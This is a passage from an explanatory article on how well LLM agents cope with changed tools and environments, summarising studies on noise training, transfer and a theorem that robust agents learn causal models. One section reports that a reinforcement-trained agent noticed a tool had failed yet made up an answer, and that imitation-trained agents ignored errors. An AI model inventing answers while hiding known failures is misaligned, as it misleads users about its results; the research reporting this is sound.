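| Irrelevant detail in the question | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| A tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| A tool tells the agent to use another one | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Questions about medical registration | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| The order in which tools depend on each other reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |

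Models trained by reinforcement usually held up better than models trained by imitation. But when the question contained irrelevant detail, the reinforcement-trained models lost a third of their accuracy, while the imitation-trained models lost less than a tenth.

The last two rows are the most informative. When every medical tool had a counterpart among the original ones, the same sequence of steps still worked. The version trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its accuracy, so it had evidently learned something more general than the tools' names. But it kept only 48% when the order of the steps was reversed, even though the tool descriptions stated the new order. Both versions had learned the sequence itself as a shortcut and often acted as if the old order still applied.

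More training could even make the model worse in absolute terms. Before any training, it answered 29% of the ordinary questions and 20% of those with the reversed order. After 400 steps of imitation it answered 81% of the ordinary ones but only 13% of the reversed ones. (By 800 steps the second figure had climbed to 40%, and Lv and colleagues do not explain why.)

They also tested questions that no agent could answer because a necessary tool had failed and had no substitute. The version trained by imitation almost never refused and tended to ignore the error. The version trained by reinforcement usually mentioned the tool failure in its reasoning, then made up an answer. Every question in training had an answer, so a rule of always answering had never failed. This is a problem for the optimistic view, because detecting the unexpected failure did not stop the model from answering.

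### Training with noise

An obvious remedy is to train models in less tidy environments. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with simulated users who were vague, changed their minds or added irrelevant information. The tools sometimes failed, or returned incomplete, misleading or redundant results.

The model made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. Training began without noise, and the method added more and harder noise whenever the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts fell below 5 percentage points. It compared each attempt only with others of the same kind, clean or noisy, so that a good attempt with noise still earned credit.

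The table averages the success rates over six areas, including retail, airlines and food delivery. "Ordinary" is the same reinforcement method without noise.

| Model and training | Clean tests | Noisy tests | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, none | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| 8 billion, with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
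| 32 billion parameters, none | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| 32 billion, ordinary | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| 32 billion, with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Ordinary training raised the success rate but barely changed the share of it lost to noise. Singh and colleagues found the same when they trained a small model with GRPO. Training with noise cut the share lost to noise by about two-fifths and slightly improved results on clean tests. On noisy retail tasks, the smaller model used about 11,000 reasoning tokens after either kind of training, so longer reasoning does not explain its improvement. After training with noise, it made fewer tool calls and wrote answers about twice as long.

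When every training attempt included noise, the smaller model succeeded on 13.25% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 21.5% under the full method, which mixed noisy and clean attempts, and 16% when trained without noise. It also did much worse on clean tasks. A model apparently needs some practice without noise before it can learn from noisy attempts.

### A general ability or more familiar environments

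These gains may mean that the models learned to adapt, or that they became familiar with a wider range of environments. To tell which, researchers would have to leave one kind of change out of training and then test the model on it. Chen and colleagues did not do this. Their noisy tests use the same two families of noise as the training, from users and from tools, and some of the same researchers built both the tests and the training method.

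Lv and colleagues come closer. They added three kinds of disturbance to their imitation data, separately and together: unexpected tool feedback followed by a correction, dead ends where the right response was to refuse, and rewritten tool names and descriptions. The first two columns of figures give the change in accuracy relative to normal conditions, in per cent.

| Disturbance in training | A familiar tool name with a new meaning | A tool redirects the agent | Refusals when no tool can work |
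|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | 1.7% |
| Dead ends only | −38.9 | −36.5 | 99.2% |
| Rewritten names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | 99.6% |

Training on each kind of disturbance mostly fixed the failures caused by that disturbance. Training on unexpected feedback barely helped with refusals, although both require reading an error message. It did reduce the harm from misleading names by about two-fifths. Overall, the training seems to have widened the range of familiar environments more than it built a general ability to adapt.

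The paper leaves unclear whether the combined training also helped with the reversed order of tools, which none of the disturbances resembles. It lists figures for this, but the losses for ordinary training are identical to those it reports elsewhere for the medical questions, so the figures probably describe that easier change.

Moving to a new environment gives mixed results as well. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning in one environment usually improved somewhat in others. But one 7-billion-parameter model's score in an online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world. The two environments have little in common, and habits learned in one can evidently displace habits that are useful in the other.

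The kind of training environment seems to matter as well as the number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, reports that agents transferred better to new domains when their training environments gave them more information to process and required more planning. Adding small random variations to the environment also improved transfer, as did having the model reason step by step during training, even where this reasoning did not raise its score on the training tasks. Reasoning may therefore help partly by changing what a model learns, as well as by helping when the model is used.

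In the urn experiments, small networks memorised the urns when trained on a few, but learned the general rule when trained on thousands. Training agents on three kinds of disturbance is more like training on a few urns. An equivalent experiment for agents would train models on increasing numbers of kinds of disturbance, then test them all on a kind that none had met. If performance on the new kind improved suddenly once training included enough kinds, that would be good evidence that a general ability had formed.

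### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which chooses well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, so shortcuts alone are not enough. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

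They measure how well an agent chooses by its regret:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy.

If an agent has zero regret under every change in the range, an observer can recover the causal model exactly from the agent's choices alone. If regret is small, the observer can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out a low-regret policy for a known change.

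The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to judge whether a program saved a file, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The program normally saves the file with probability p, which the observer does not know. The observer now makes saving fail in a share q of cases and tells the agent so. The file exists with probability (1 − q)p, and the best answer switches from "saved" to "not saved" when

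(1 − q)p = 1/2.

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The observer repeats this with the disk forced to be nearly full, and the agent switches at q = 1/6, which gives p = 0.6. From these two switching points, the observer can infer that a nearly full disk makes saving less reliable, and by how much. If the agent had only a habit of answering "saved", it would not have switched at the right points, and its regret would have been higher.

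This supports part of the optimistic view, since an agent with a causal model could cope with changes it had never met. It also explains why more of the same data may not produce such a model. If every training log shows the word "done" next to a saved file, an agent cannot tell from the logs alone whether the program checks the file before printing the word or prints it regardless. It needs cases in which something interfered with the save, or some other source of knowledge about how the program works.

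The theorem makes strong assumptions, however. It covers only decisions, such as diagnoses and predictions, that do not affect the part of the environment that determines their value. This excludes an agent that edits files, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, and the result fails in rare, finely balanced environments. Above all, regret must stay low under every local change to every relevant variable, and under every mixture of such changes. No language model in the tests above comes close to that standard. Richens and Everitt expect that an observer could recover only part of the causal model from an agent that copes with only some changes.

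The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that a simple reward may not be enough to teach it. Their converse result concerns changes the agent knows about, so it does not guarantee that an agent with a causal model will notice an unannounced change. Noticing the change was the difficulty in *AdaExploreBench* and in most of AGNI's tasks, where a note describing the change recovered much of the lost performance. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of variables, so it does not cover an environment that gains something new, such as a tool written after the agent was trained.
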